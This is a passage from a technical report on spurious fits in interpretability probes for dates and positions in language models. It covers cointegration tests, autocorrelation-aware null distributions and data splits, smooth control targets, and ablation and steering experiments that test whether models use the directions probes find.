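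For Llama-2-7B, with an R² of 0.78, the test statistic is −68. Even a poor probe with an R² of 0.1 would score −20, far below every threshold in the table. The test rejects because one person's individual error does not carry over to the next, which was not in dispute. Averaging the errors by year would produce a proper time series, but the target would again be a straight line.

With one activation vector per date, a probe with thousands of weights can fit every date exactly, leaving no residuals to test. Testing its errors on randomly held-out dates instead does not solve the problem. A probe that interpolates along a random walk makes small errors that look like independent noise, so it would pass the test even if the activations only drifted.

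MacKinnon's thresholds cover at most 12 series. In the table's middle column, the square of the threshold rises by about 2.5 with each added series. If that continued, the threshold for a probe with 128 inputs would be about −18, and much further below zero in a short record.

Fixing the weights in advance avoids this problem. MacKinnon notes that if the weights are known, one can compute the combination and apply an ordinary unit-root test. The threshold is then −2.86 again, regardless of the number of inputs. For a drifting target, a researcher could fit the probe on earlier years, freeze it, and test its errors in later years. If the target and the activations drift independently in those years, the errors will drift too, whatever the weights.

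### Choosing from many drifting series

Economists also sometimes have too many candidate regressors for the standard tests. In *Detecting Sparse Cointegration*, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2026) assume that only a few of the candidates matter. They select these with the adaptive lasso, a regression that sets many weights to exactly zero by penalizing the absolute size of each weight, with a heavier penalty on weights that were small in an initial fit. They then compare how well a unit-root model and a stationary model fit the residuals.

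In their simulations, the target depended on five of 10, 50 or 100 drifting series, plus an error that was either stationary or a random walk. When the error was independent noise, the candidates were not cointegrated with each other, and each series had 1,000 values, the method picked exactly the right five out of 10 in every trial. With 100 candidates, it did so in only 35% of trials, mainly because it added irrelevant series rather than missed relevant ones.

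If the error is a random walk, the regression is spurious, because no combination of the candidate regressors can remove the random walk. Gonzalo and Pitarakis prove that in this case the adaptive lasso keeps every candidate as the series get longer, provided that the candidates are not cointegrated with each other. In finite samples, the many extra weights fit so much of the drift that the residuals look stationary.

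Their remedy is to cap the number of series the regression can keep. With the cap, the method correctly identified a spurious regression in 97% to 99% of trials with 10 candidates, and in 80% to 89% with 50 or 100. Without the cap, the success rate with many candidates was far lower. Even without any selection, the method wrongly classified slowly fading true errors (φ = 0.9, 500 values) as a random walk in about 80% of trials.

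This is the closest econometric work to probing, but it does not apply directly. The initial fit uses least squares, which has no unique solution when there are more activation coordinates than dates, and the theory assumes that the number of candidates stays fixed as the series get longer. A direction in activation space may also involve thousands of coordinates, each with a small weight, so a cap of about ten would exclude it even if it were real. The method would be better suited to a short list of features that a researcher chose beforehand.

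### Probes for interest rates and inflation

In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) trained probes on economic series to argue that a successful probe does not show that a model understands its subject. Several of the probes' targets drift, so cointegration tests could apply.

One experiment uses US Treasury yields, the interest rates on government bonds of different maturities. A small neural network with a six-neuron bottleneck predicts economic growth from quarterly yields. A ridge probe then uses the six activations to predict the average yield, or level, and the spread between ten-year and three-month yields. The probe followed both reasonably well, especially the spread, on the quarters used to train it.

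A close in-sample fit to a drifting series is weak evidence by itself, since a few irrelevant random walks can often produce one. The natural check for the level is an Engle-Granger test with seven series, the target and the six activations. With 114 quarters, the number in the paper's growth regressions, the 5% critical value is about −5.15. Johansen's test would also work, but it might find relationships among the activations that don't involve the level.

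The spread between short- and long-term interest rates probably needs a different check. Engle and Granger found that the two rates are cointegrated, so the spread may already be stationary. If a unit-root test confirmed this, a stationary residual would not be evidence of a real relationship. The remaining problem would be the spread's strong autocorrelation, which would require a method such as FGLS.

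Here the activations must be related to the yields, because the network computes them from the yields. A cointegration test would show only whether the probe's errors are nonstationary. If they are, the network may have discarded part of the level, or it may have kept all of it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. According to *Spurious Sparks of AGI*, the blog post that preceded the paper, the bottleneck neurons use a function that keeps their values between −1 and 1. They therefore respond less and less as yields become very high or low, and they cannot follow an exact random walk indefinitely.

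The paper's language-model experiment is closer to the probes for dates. FOMC-RoBERTa is a model fine-tuned to classify sentences from the US Federal Reserve by whether they favour higher or lower interest rates. Altmeyer and colleagues reduced its activations to 128 principal components at each layer and trained probes to predict inflation and Treasury yields. They tested the probes only on data from after the training period, so the probes' weights were fixed before the test period began.

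For the yields, one could average the errors over all the sentences from each date and apply an ordinary unit-root test, even with 128 inputs. Inflation is already a rate of change in prices, so it may not need a cointegration test. One could find out by first running a unit-root test on the inflation series.

Altmeyer and colleagues instead compared the probes with autoregressions, which predict each series from its own recent values. This baseline is hard to beat for a drifting series, because the last value is usually a good forecast of the next. The probes did better on average for most of the targets, but the differences were generally not significant given the variation between the five test periods. The activations thus added little, if anything, to the information in the series' own past.

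Time-series tests have no role in a third experiment, because its data are places, which have no order in time. Altmeyer and colleagues gave an untrained network the noisy coordinates of 4,217 places, a few other features of each place, and 490 random features. A linear probe on the network's 400 hidden neurons could still roughly locate held-out places on a map. The relationship it found is real, because the coordinates were in the input and a random layer preserves much of its input. The relevant comparison is a probe trained directly on the input features.

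They also tested the inflation probe on sentences they wrote about rising and falling prices, and on similar ones about the numbers of hawks and doves, such as "The number of hawks is at all-time highs." The probe predicted higher inflation for growing bird populations and lower inflation for shrinking ones, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for prices. In real Federal Reserve texts, words about rising and falling mostly refer to the economy, so a probe that relied on those words could have stationary errors and pass every test in this section.

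The bird experiment used only ten sentences in each group, and Altmeyer and colleagues chose half of them by hand from candidates ranked by the probe's predictions. The experiment shows that sentences can mislead the probe in this way, but not that they often do.

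## Data splits and null distributions that respect serial dependence

The residuals of a probe for a date or a position are not worth testing, but a researcher can still compare the probe's score with a null distribution, the scores it would get if the activations were unrelated to the target. The comparison is fair only if the null scores come from data that keep whatever made the original fit easy, which for a target such as a year includes its smoothness.

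### Random labels set a low bar

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard comparison for probes, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. If "dog" gets label 7, it has that label in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

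Hewitt and Liang tested this on parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was right for 97.2% of words on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Judging by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

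Random-label controls are much less useful for dates. If each historical figure gets a random year, memorised labels don't help with held-out names, because each person appears only once in the data. The held-out R² is then about zero or below for any probe, so subtracting it from the R² on the real dates adds no information.

Shuffling the years between dates fails for a related reason. The table returns to the earlier random walk of 100 dates and shows how well the same interpolating probe predicts other targets at every fifth date, after training on the rest. (These are original calculations.)

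| Target | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.99999 |
| The dates in shuffled order | −0.5 |
| A random walk unrelated to the activations | 0.97 |
| One full cosine wave over the 100 dates | 0.99995 |

With a shuffled target, a held-out value is unrelated to its neighbours, so interpolation fails. (Tuning the penalty would raise the −0.5 to about zero.) The date probe therefore looks highly selective even though the activations only drift. The two smooth targets show that a probe would fit almost any slowly changing target.

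*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in brain recordings. The study reconstructed eight features of a spoken story from the electrical brain activity of 121 listeners. One of the highest correlations was for speech loudness filtered to between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second. This signal is close to a sine wave and easy to reconstruct, but it carries almost no information about the speech. Shuffling a feature's values over time gave a null distribution that was far too narrow, which makes accidental correlations look significant.

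### Simulated neurons with nothing to encode

Neuroscientists face much the same problem as probing researchers because they often predict a slowly changing quantity from many drifting signals. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2021) compared the available remedies on simulated data with known answers.

Each simulation had 10 neurons and 200 trials. A neuron's firing rate shifted up or down at about two random times, on top of slow noise. Harris used the firing rates to predict two kinds of behavioural variable, both independent of the neurons. One switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials, like the blocks of an experiment, and the other drifted in the same way as the neurons. Firing rates often drift like this in real recordings. *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, in The Transmitter, gives the example of an electrode that loses a neuron after the first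 100 trials, which makes the neuron seem to encode whatever condition those trials happened to share.

Before comparing the methods, Harris defined what a correlation between two time series is: a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment, rather than across time points within one session. If *x* stands for all the firing rates in a session and *y* for the entire behavioural record, the two are independent when

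$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y)$$

Under this definition, each series can be strongly autocorrelated, and each session counts as one observation no matter how many trials it has. Showing a correlation directly requires a single set of prediction weights that works in every session.

The table shows how often each method found a relationship in 1,000 simulations where there was none.

| Method | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
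|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, blocks of consecutive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Forecasting later blocks from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

For cross-validation and forecasting, a false positive is any simulation in which the predictions were more accurate than the training mean. This criterion is looser than significance at the 5% level, but ten irrelevant regressors would normally make held-out predictions worse than a constant guess, so a 92% false-positive rate is a clear failure. The blocks were only 20 trials long and much of the drift lasted longer, so weights fitted to the neighbouring blocks still predicted the held-out block.

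Harris also tried to remove the autocorrelation before testing by predicting each value from the previous one and keeping the errors. Slow trends remained, and the F test still gave too many false positives, because a sudden shift in firing rate does not follow such a simple model. Harris reports false positive rates of up to 100% for methods based on cross-validation, circular shifts, phase randomisation or detrending.

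### Redrawing, swapping and shifting

Three of the tests that Harris examined do control false positives, each under a different condition.

The pseudosession test requires the experimenter to have drawn one of the series at random, as with a schedule of blocks. The experimenter draws many new schedules by the same rule and refits the model to each. The p-value is the share of new schedules that the firing rates fit at least as well as they fit the real one. The new schedules have the same autocorrelation as the real one, so accidental fits are equally likely for both. The test is valid for any measure of fit, even an in-sample one, although a poor measure makes real effects harder to detect.

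If the experimenter cannot control either series, the session permutation test compares sessions recorded under the same conditions. With *V* as the measure of fit, it compares the total for the true pairs with the total after swapping whole behavioural records between sessions:

$$\sum_s V(x_s, y_s) \quad \text{against} \quad \sum_s V(x_s, y_{\pi(s)})$$

Here π is a permutation of the sessions. Five sessions allow 120 pairings, so if the true pairing fits best, the p-value is 1/120. A significant result can still come from something that varies between sessions. For example, if recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from one session to the next, they will match within sessions without any direct link.

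The linear shift test needs only one session, but assumes that at least one series is stationary. Harris fitted the middle part of the behavioural record to the simultaneous firing rates, then to equally long stretches of firing rates that began 1 to 19 trials earlier or later. The test detects a relationship only if the simultaneous stretch fits best of the 39. In simulations with a real relationship, the test detected it 100% of the time with the switching variable and 89% of the time with the drifting one.

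Circular shifting looks similar but moves the values that run off the end of the series back to the beginning. This creates a jump where the old end meets the old beginning, which makes the shifted series a worse predictor, so the true alignment looks better than chance even when it isn't. Geirnaert and colleagues also found that, in five-second windows, small shifts leave a slow signal almost unchanged, so many of the "null" correlations are as high as the real ones. Researchers still use the method, and *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, a study of monkeys, describes it as an appropriate null for series with slow dynamics. It is appropriate only if every rotation of the series was equally likely to occur.

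Geirnaert and colleagues argue that each way of randomising data corresponds to a different null hypothesis, so there is no single correct one. Phase randomisation, for example, keeps the strength of each frequency but destroys sudden onsets. They prefer to pair the brain's response with a real stretch of speech from another part of the recording, which assumes that the speech is roughly stationary.

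Session permutation is weak when there are few sessions. With three, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. A recent refinement, the permute-match test, lowers this limit if every series *x* fits its own partner *y* better than it fits any other. The argument is short. If the sessions are independent repeats and *x* is unrelated to *y*, then for a given set of *n* records *y*, each *x* fits one of them best, with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that are the same for every *x*. The probability that each *x* fits its own partner best is therefore

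$$q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n \le \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

because numbers that add up to 1 have the largest product when they are equal. With three sessions the limit is 1/27, and with four it is 1/256 instead of 1/24. If the researcher also accepts a perfect match in the other direction, where every *y* fits its own *x* best, the p-value doubles. Without a perfect match, the test falls back on ordinary permutation. The saving is useful for studies that compare whole language models, because each additional training run is expensive.

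### Cryptocurrency in the mouse brain

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, tried some of these tests on real recordings. The data contained 40,010 neurons from 58 mice passively watching visual stimuli. Meijer correlated each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. 70.5% of the neurons correlated significantly with the price, compared with 4.9% for a series of random numbers.

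A strict Bonferroni correction for the number of neurons tested still left 34.7% of them significant. The correction assumes that each test is valid on its own. Filtering the slow trends out of the prices greatly reduced the number of significant neurons, while filtering out the faster fluctuations slightly increased it.

Meijer then built three null distributions. Shuffling the prices left 41.5% of neurons significant, because shuffling removes the slow trend. The share fell to 5.6% with 1,000 price series from other times in 2019 and 2020, a form of session permutation, and to 4.2% with the linear shift test, both close to the intended 5%. In these two cases, a standard correction for multiple tests removed almost all the remaining false positives.

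### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Some neuroscientists use a language model's activations, the same regressors as in a probe, to predict the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three data sets from an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues and found that changing how the data were split could reverse the results.

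In the main data set, people read passages of three or four sentences in a brain scanner, which recorded one image per sentence. A shuffled split can put two sentences of a passage in the training data and a third in the test data, while a contiguous split keeps each passage together. Feghhi and colleagues predicted the images from each layer of GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers. The early and late layers predicted best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers predicted best with contiguous splits. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

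To find out why, they built features that contain no information about language. Each sentence gets its own coordinate, and a blur spreads some of its value to the other sentences of the same passage. The features are therefore similar within a passage and don't overlap between passages. With shuffled splits, they predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. In a second data set, based on spoken stories, their R² was 104 times that of GPT2-XL.

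*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more models. With contiguous splits, the blurred features had no predictive power, as their construction guarantees. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero. A headline result of the 2021 study no longer held, because among models that process words in context, those that predicted the next word better did not predict brain activity significantly better.

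Contiguous splits do not remove confounds that recur in every passage. Even with whole passages held out, position, word rate and static word embeddings together accounted for more than 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the main data set. For an untrained GPT2-XL, position and word rate alone accounted for over 98%.

These findings apply mainly to a few data sets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 language studies that used other brain recordings and found only one with shuffled splits. However, of the eight studies they identified as shuffling, only one clearly said so. In *Open reviews* (2025), a neuroscientist who reviewed the preprint agreed that shuffled splits are wrong for such data, but warned against judging the whole field by this result. The reviewer noted that larger studies with natural stories did find the link with next-word prediction. The reviewer also recommended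 stricter tests, such as using entirely new stories, testing on words that never occur in the training data, and resetting the language model's context at each boundary between training and test data.

Later work has adopted several of these safeguards. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025), a software library for such studies, offers shuffled splits, contiguous splits, and contiguous splits that discard the samples next to each boundary. On two sets of recordings, scores were much higher with shuffled splits than with contiguous ones, and lowest when the boundary samples were discarded. The library also includes features that contain only autocorrelation, as a control. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, held out contiguous blocks and compared each score with the best of several controls, including random features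 with matched autocorrelation. Positive scores were common, but only 67 of 432 combinations of data set, model, layer and measure met the criterion.

### Splits for probes

The recommendations from here on are proposals that adapt these methods to time probes, except where they name a study.

For position, the test data should be whole documents. If a researcher divides one long document instead, the model should process the two parts separately, because otherwise the activations in the second part depend on the first. Researchers should choose the layer the same way, because a layer whose activations change slowly may do best on held-out tokens but poorly on new documents, as the early and late layers of GPT2-XL did with brain data.

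When a probe predicts people's dates, whole groups could be held out of training and used for testing, such as all composers or everyone from one country. A probe that has learned how the vocabulary of French politics changed should do worse on Japanese painters. Testing on names that share no words with the training names would also help, since words in a name can hint at a date.

If there is only one vector per date, the researcher should hold out an end of the range, because a probe can interpolate across a gap in the middle. Feghhi and colleagues, like Harris, compare errors with those of a constant guess at the mean of the training data. This is sensible for a brain signal but not for a date. In the random-walk example, a probe trained on dates 1 to 80 predicts about 80 for every later date. The training mean, 40.5, is much further from the truth, so the probe would score 0.94 despite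 having found only drift. Measured against the mean of the test dates, as in the earlier table, its R² is −3.3. The natural benchmark is a constant guess at the last trained date, and only a probe that clearly beats it shows that the direction for time continues past the training dates.

### Smooth control targets

A control task for dates should replace the years with a target that is random but equally smooth. One way is to add up slow waves with random heights:

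$$f(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{a_k}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

Here *n* is the length of the record, *K* is the number of waves, and the $a_k$ are independent normal draws. With many waves, *f* looks like a random walk. Dividing by $k^2$ instead of *k* makes it smoother. Everyone who died in the same year gets the same value of *f*. The researcher fits a probe to each of several hundred such targets, using the same split and procedure for choosing the penalty, and compares the resulting R² values with the R² for the date.

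Two extreme cases show how to read the result. If the activations contain one straight direction for time plus noise, a probe can predict *f* only to the extent that *f* correlates with the date. If that correlation is *r*, the control's R² is *r*² times the date's R². A full wave is uncorrelated with the date, so it scores zero. If the activations instead follow a path that bends through many dimensions, as a random walk does, the controls score almost as well as the date.

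However, high control scores do not show that the model lacks a timeline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this problem for ordinary control tasks. Its probe reached 74% accuracy on random labels for words, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself learned little. A model that represents the current word already contains the information needed to look up that word's label, even though control tasks assume that a representation cannot contain a random target. Similarly, a model with a rich, curved representation of years contains the information needed to compute a smooth function of the year. Karkada and colleagues' account of word statistics predicts such a curve.

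Predicting the date better than the control targets is not conclusive either, because a straight line is smoother than nearly any alternative. If roughness is the sum of squared steps divided by the variance, any target uncorrelated with the date is at least 3.3 times as rough as the date. Noise makes rougher targets harder to recover, so the date has an advantage even when the activations only drift.

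The release dates in Llama-2-7B illustrate how large this advantage can be. After rotation, Modell's first five functions of the year each had an R² of 0.34 to 0.44. Suppose the activations were a high-dimensional random walk with independent noise, and a probe predicted the slowest wave with an R² of 0.8. The next four waves would have 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25 of its variance, so their R² would be 0.50, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.14. The average of all five is 0.39, and a rotation does not change it. This original calculation assumes that the works are spread evenly over the years. A generic smooth path therefore explains Modell's results about as well as a dedicated scale for years does. Other evidence already rules out chance drift here, but the order in which functions become decodable does little to identify the cause.

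Smooth controls are most useful for showing that a high R² is not unusual. If a probe fits most slowly varying curves with an R² of 0.95, an R² of 0.96 for the year is unremarkable.

### Labels that are the same in every document

Swapping labels between documents is a good test when the documents have different labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies it to models that track a changing state along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For each control probe, it swaps the complete series of labels between sequences, which preserves how the labels change over time. The control probes were no more accurate than predictions from position alone, scoring 50% on the odd-or-even task and about 24% and 18% on two harder tasks. The real probes were at least 93.8% accurate.

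*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) separates position from other information in a similar way. Its probes predict whether a model succeeds after researchers insert an activation from a written chain of reasoning. The model succeeds more often when the activation comes from earlier in the chain, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. The paper therefore shuffles the outcomes among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis scored higher on the real outcomes than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

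Neither swapping labels between documents nor redrawing them works when position is the target. Every document is labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on, so swapping changes nothing and there is no other sequence to draw. The linear shift test does not help either, because shifting the positions only adds a constant, which the probe's intercept absorbs. If activations do track position, every stretch of text will fit about equally well, and the true alignment will not stand out.

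For each held-out document, a researcher could calculate the covariance between position and the predictions of a probe trained on other documents. Reversing the positions changes the sign of this covariance. If activations only drift in a random direction in each document, positive and negative signs are equally likely, so flipping the signs at random gives a null distribution. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations of signs, so ten positive covariances would give a p-value of about 0.001. This would be strong evidence against chance drift, but a structure shared across documents, such as an introduction followed by a conclusion, could also produce ten positive covariances.

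Progress through a chain of reasoning is easier to test, because traces differ in length. A researcher could take the first 4,000 tokens of many traces, shuffle the final lengths among them, and refit the probe. The accuracy that remains comes from position, and the drop in accuracy comes from losing information about length, which might only reflect the difficulty of the question.

The pseudosession test suits training order because the experimenter controls it. Six groups of entities have 720 possible orders. If the experimenter draws one at random for a new run, a probe trained on other runs can rank the groups, and the experimenter can compare that ranking with all 720 orders. Even a single new run can then give a p-value as low as 1/720. Such a result would show that the activations reflect training order, though this might still be because older memories are weaker.

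### One history

Calendar time is the hardest case because there is only one history to sample. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* calls this the "n-of-one problem" and compares it to examining a single patient to find out whether diabetes and vision loss are related. A second model trained on the same newspapers will have different weights, but any accidental drift in news topics will still be in its training data.

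Testing a probe on text in another language helps only a little. Japanese and French newspapers use different vocabularies, but they reported on the same wars and inventions. A probe that works on both could have learned the order of those events.

A researcher could get independent repeats from synthetic corpora by inventing several centuries of people and events, letting the vocabulary drift at random from one generation to the next, and training a small model on the resulting texts. Repeating this with newly drawn histories would show how well a probe can date people when time leaves no consistent trace. The researcher could also separate vocabulary from dates, for example by giving two fictional societies the same sequence of styles and inventions 200 years apart and stating the years explicitly in some of the texts. A probe that tracks dates should place the societies 200 years apart,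 while one that relies on vocabulary should date them alike. However, a small model trained on invented history may represent time differently from a large one trained on real history.

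## Interventions on the directions that probes find

Better data splits and null distributions can show whether a probe's fit is real, but not whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. The result is evidence about the model's computation, but only indirect evidence about whether the fit was spurious.

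### Removing and adding a direction

Ablation removes a direction from the activations. If *u* is a vector of length one that points along the probe's weights, each activation *x* becomes

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

The probe then predicts the same date for every name. To remove several perpendicular directions at once, a researcher makes them the rows of a matrix *U* and computes $x' = x - U^{\top}Ux$.

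Steering adds a direction instead. With *W* as the probe's weights, the following shift raises its prediction by δ years:

$$x' = x + \delta\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

As with the sentence timers, intervening on the direction changes the decoded value whether or not the model uses that direction, so only a change in the model's output is evidence that the model uses it.

If ablation leaves the answers unchanged, the model does not rely on that direction, at that layer, for that task. The probe's fit may still be real. The model may store the date without using it, hold a second copy in other directions, or have passed the information to later tokens before the ablated layer. It may also need the direction for a different task. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited a model's weights so that its verb tenses implied that the current year was 2041, but it still answered 2023 when asked for the year.

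If intervening on a direction changes the model's answers, the model uses something along that direction, but it may not be time. Zeroing Gurnee and Tegmark's time neurons mostly disrupted song and album titles. Intervening on a direction for an era's vocabulary would also affect the output, because it would make some words more likely than others.

Even a direction that comes from chance drift could affect what a model writes. If a probe dates monthly averages of news articles, its direction is roughly the difference between the topics of the last month and those of the first. Adding that direction to a model's activations might well make the model write about later events.

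Ablation can also do damage just by making the activations unusual. If the component along a direction averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, setting it to zero moves a typical activation by five standard deviations. Setting the component to its average instead avoids this problem.

### Counting the days between two dates

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2 2B questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" The model answered 42% correctly.

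Days of the year form a circle, with 31 December next to 1 January, so the probe predicts two numbers for day *t*, sin(2π*t*/365) and cos(2π*t*/365). Its R² reached 0.996 at the best layer and was 0.98 on held-out prompts at layer 1. Removing the probe's directions at layer 1 lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

They compared this with a subspace, or set of directions, from a method called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). In its standard form, DAS looks for the part of the activations that holds a particular variable. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it this way to find their direction for verb tense. They ran the model on two prompts, such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there", and copied whatever lay in a candidate subspace from one to the other:

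$$x'_{\text{first}} = x_{\text{first}} + U^{\top}U\,(x_{\text{second}} - x_{\text{first}})$$

The method adjusts *U* step by step until the copied part makes the model respond to the first prompt as if it contained the second year.

Fadnavis and colleagues changed the objective to find the subspace whose removal most damages the answers. They trained on 232 questions and tested on 100 others. Removing the resulting four-dimensional subspace reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%, while removing four random directions reduced it by 0.04 points on average. In three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the same procedure reduced accuracy from 44–51% to 0–6%.

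Removing the probe's two directions has little effect, which shows only that the model does not need them. The activations must still carry the dates somehow, because a correct answer depends on them. "March" and "April" differ in many ways besides their positions on a circle, and the model could use those differences instead.

The fit was not spurious in the econometric sense either, because the date is written in the prompt and even a random network keeps different words apart to some extent. In Pythia 1.4B, the R² was 0.956 before any training. A high R² for a date that appears in the text is therefore very weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the calendar.

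The drop in accuracy to 0% is also hard to interpret, because a search for the subspace whose removal does the most damage will find one whether or not it has anything to do with dates. The subspace accounted for 19% of the activations' length, compared with 4% for four random directions. Some of the sparse-autoencoder features closest to it respond to forms of the verb "to be", so it may partly encode the question's grammar. On differently worded questions, removing it lowered accuracy only from 17.5% to 8.5%.

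However, accuracy on simple addition and counting stayed at 100% without the subspace, so removing it does not impair everything the model does. The standard version of DAS would be a stricter test. If the subspace holds the dates, replacing 15 March with 15 April inside it should lower the answer by exactly 31 days.

### Why 88 degrees means little

Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the angles between the probe's subspace and the damaging one. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The angles averaged about 88°, so the subspaces are almost perpendicular.

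Almost any two small subspaces in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, as are the steps of a high-dimensional random walk. For two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is *k*/*d*. With *k* = 4 and Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this gives a typical angle of 87.6°.

An angle of 88° therefore shows only that the probe's subspace is no closer to the damaging one than a random subspace would be. Fadnavis and colleagues make this comparison themselves, but they go on to conclude that the probe carries no more information about the model's computation than a random subspace. Their other results show why the angle cannot support that conclusion:

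| Directions removed | Average angle to the damaging subspace | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Four random directions | 87.6° | 0.04 |
| The probe's directions | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| The four directions to which the answer is most sensitive | 85.3° | 6 |
| The four largest principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |

The principal components are within a degree of the random angle, but removing them cuts the model's accuracy by almost half. Fadnavis and colleagues' proof that the angles limit the damage assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. In their data, however, the average activations for the 365 days vary mostly in about 12 directions, so a slight tilt towards one of these can greatly increase the damage.

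A probe's weights can also point far from the direction in which the date changes the activations. In an example constructed for this report, one coordinate holds the date plus a disturbance, and another holds a tenth of the disturbance. Subtracting ten times the second from the first gives the exact date, so the probe's weights are (1, −10). But changing the date changes only the first coordinate, and the direction (1, 0) is 84° from the probe's. If the disturbance's standard deviation is a third of the date's, a new probe fitted after ablating the first probe's direction would still have an R² of 0.90.

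The Gemma probe may be partly like this. Its two directions account for 1.6% of the activations' length, about half as much as two random directions would. Refitting a probe after the ablation would show how much information was left. Leftover information is probably not the whole explanation, though, because two methods designed to erase whatever linear probes can read did not lower the model's accuracy either.

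### Brackets, where the solution is known

In most tasks, nobody knows which variables a model needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by training small two-layer models on nested brackets, such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, a model needs to know the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, but not the depth (the number of open brackets).

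Probes could still decode depth, with an R² of 0.71 to 0.89 in the four models trained on the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth direction did not affect accuracy, but blocking attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered it by 97 points for brackets at least ten positions apart. Blocking a random attention link lowered accuracy by about one point.

Sharma and colleagues also removed directions found by their probes from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to compute its weights. With eight directions removed, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original probes came from the output of the final layer, after the model has already attended to the bracket, so an ablation there may be too late to have much effect. This could explain why the model seems to hold the information without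 using it.

Their random baseline gave different results from the one in Gemma. Removing two random directions lowered performance by 20 points on average, while removing two directions found by a probe for distance within the nesting did not lower it. These activations have only 64 dimensions, so a random direction is much more likely to overlap with directions the model uses. An ablation that does less damage than a random one can therefore still affect the computation, and random baselines are not directly comparable between small and large models.

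A second experiment shows that searching only one layer can miss the mechanism. Sharma and colleagues trained four models to match a verb to its subject. Blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced three of them to guessing. The fourth had also learned to use the first layer, and it failed completely only when they blocked the link in both layers.

### Changing the date but not the wording

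An experiment that separates time from the vocabulary of an era has to change one and hold the other fixed. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) comes close to this by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The paper tests four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that the models could recall for both years.

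Niwa and colleagues copied the activation at the end of the name from one prompt into a second. This made the answer for the first prompt's year more likely and the answer for the second prompt's year less likely, while answers for other years changed little. The shift is in the expected direction, and a difference in the surrounding words cannot explain it.

This change was mostly specific to each name, however, whereas a probe's direction is the same for every name. Niwa and colleagues averaged the difference in activation between two years over other names and added that average instead. This average recovered at most 10% of the difference between the two prompts' scores, compared with 24% to 38% for the name's own activation. A single direction for time is a special case of a shared shift, so it could not be expected to do better. These models seem to select facts by year mostly through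 something other than a shared shift.

The year has an effect at the name, but the last token of the prompt can also attend to the year directly. In most cases each route helped the model even when the other was blocked, so ablating only at the name would underestimate how much the model uses the year.

These experiments cannot show whether the effect is graded, because a football club is either right or wrong for a given year. Verb tense has the same limitation, since it has only two values in van Adrichem and colleagues' test. Modell's steering of release dates comes closer to showing this, because the titles stayed the same and the answers were years. But a vector for 1995 could contain anything typical of works from that year.

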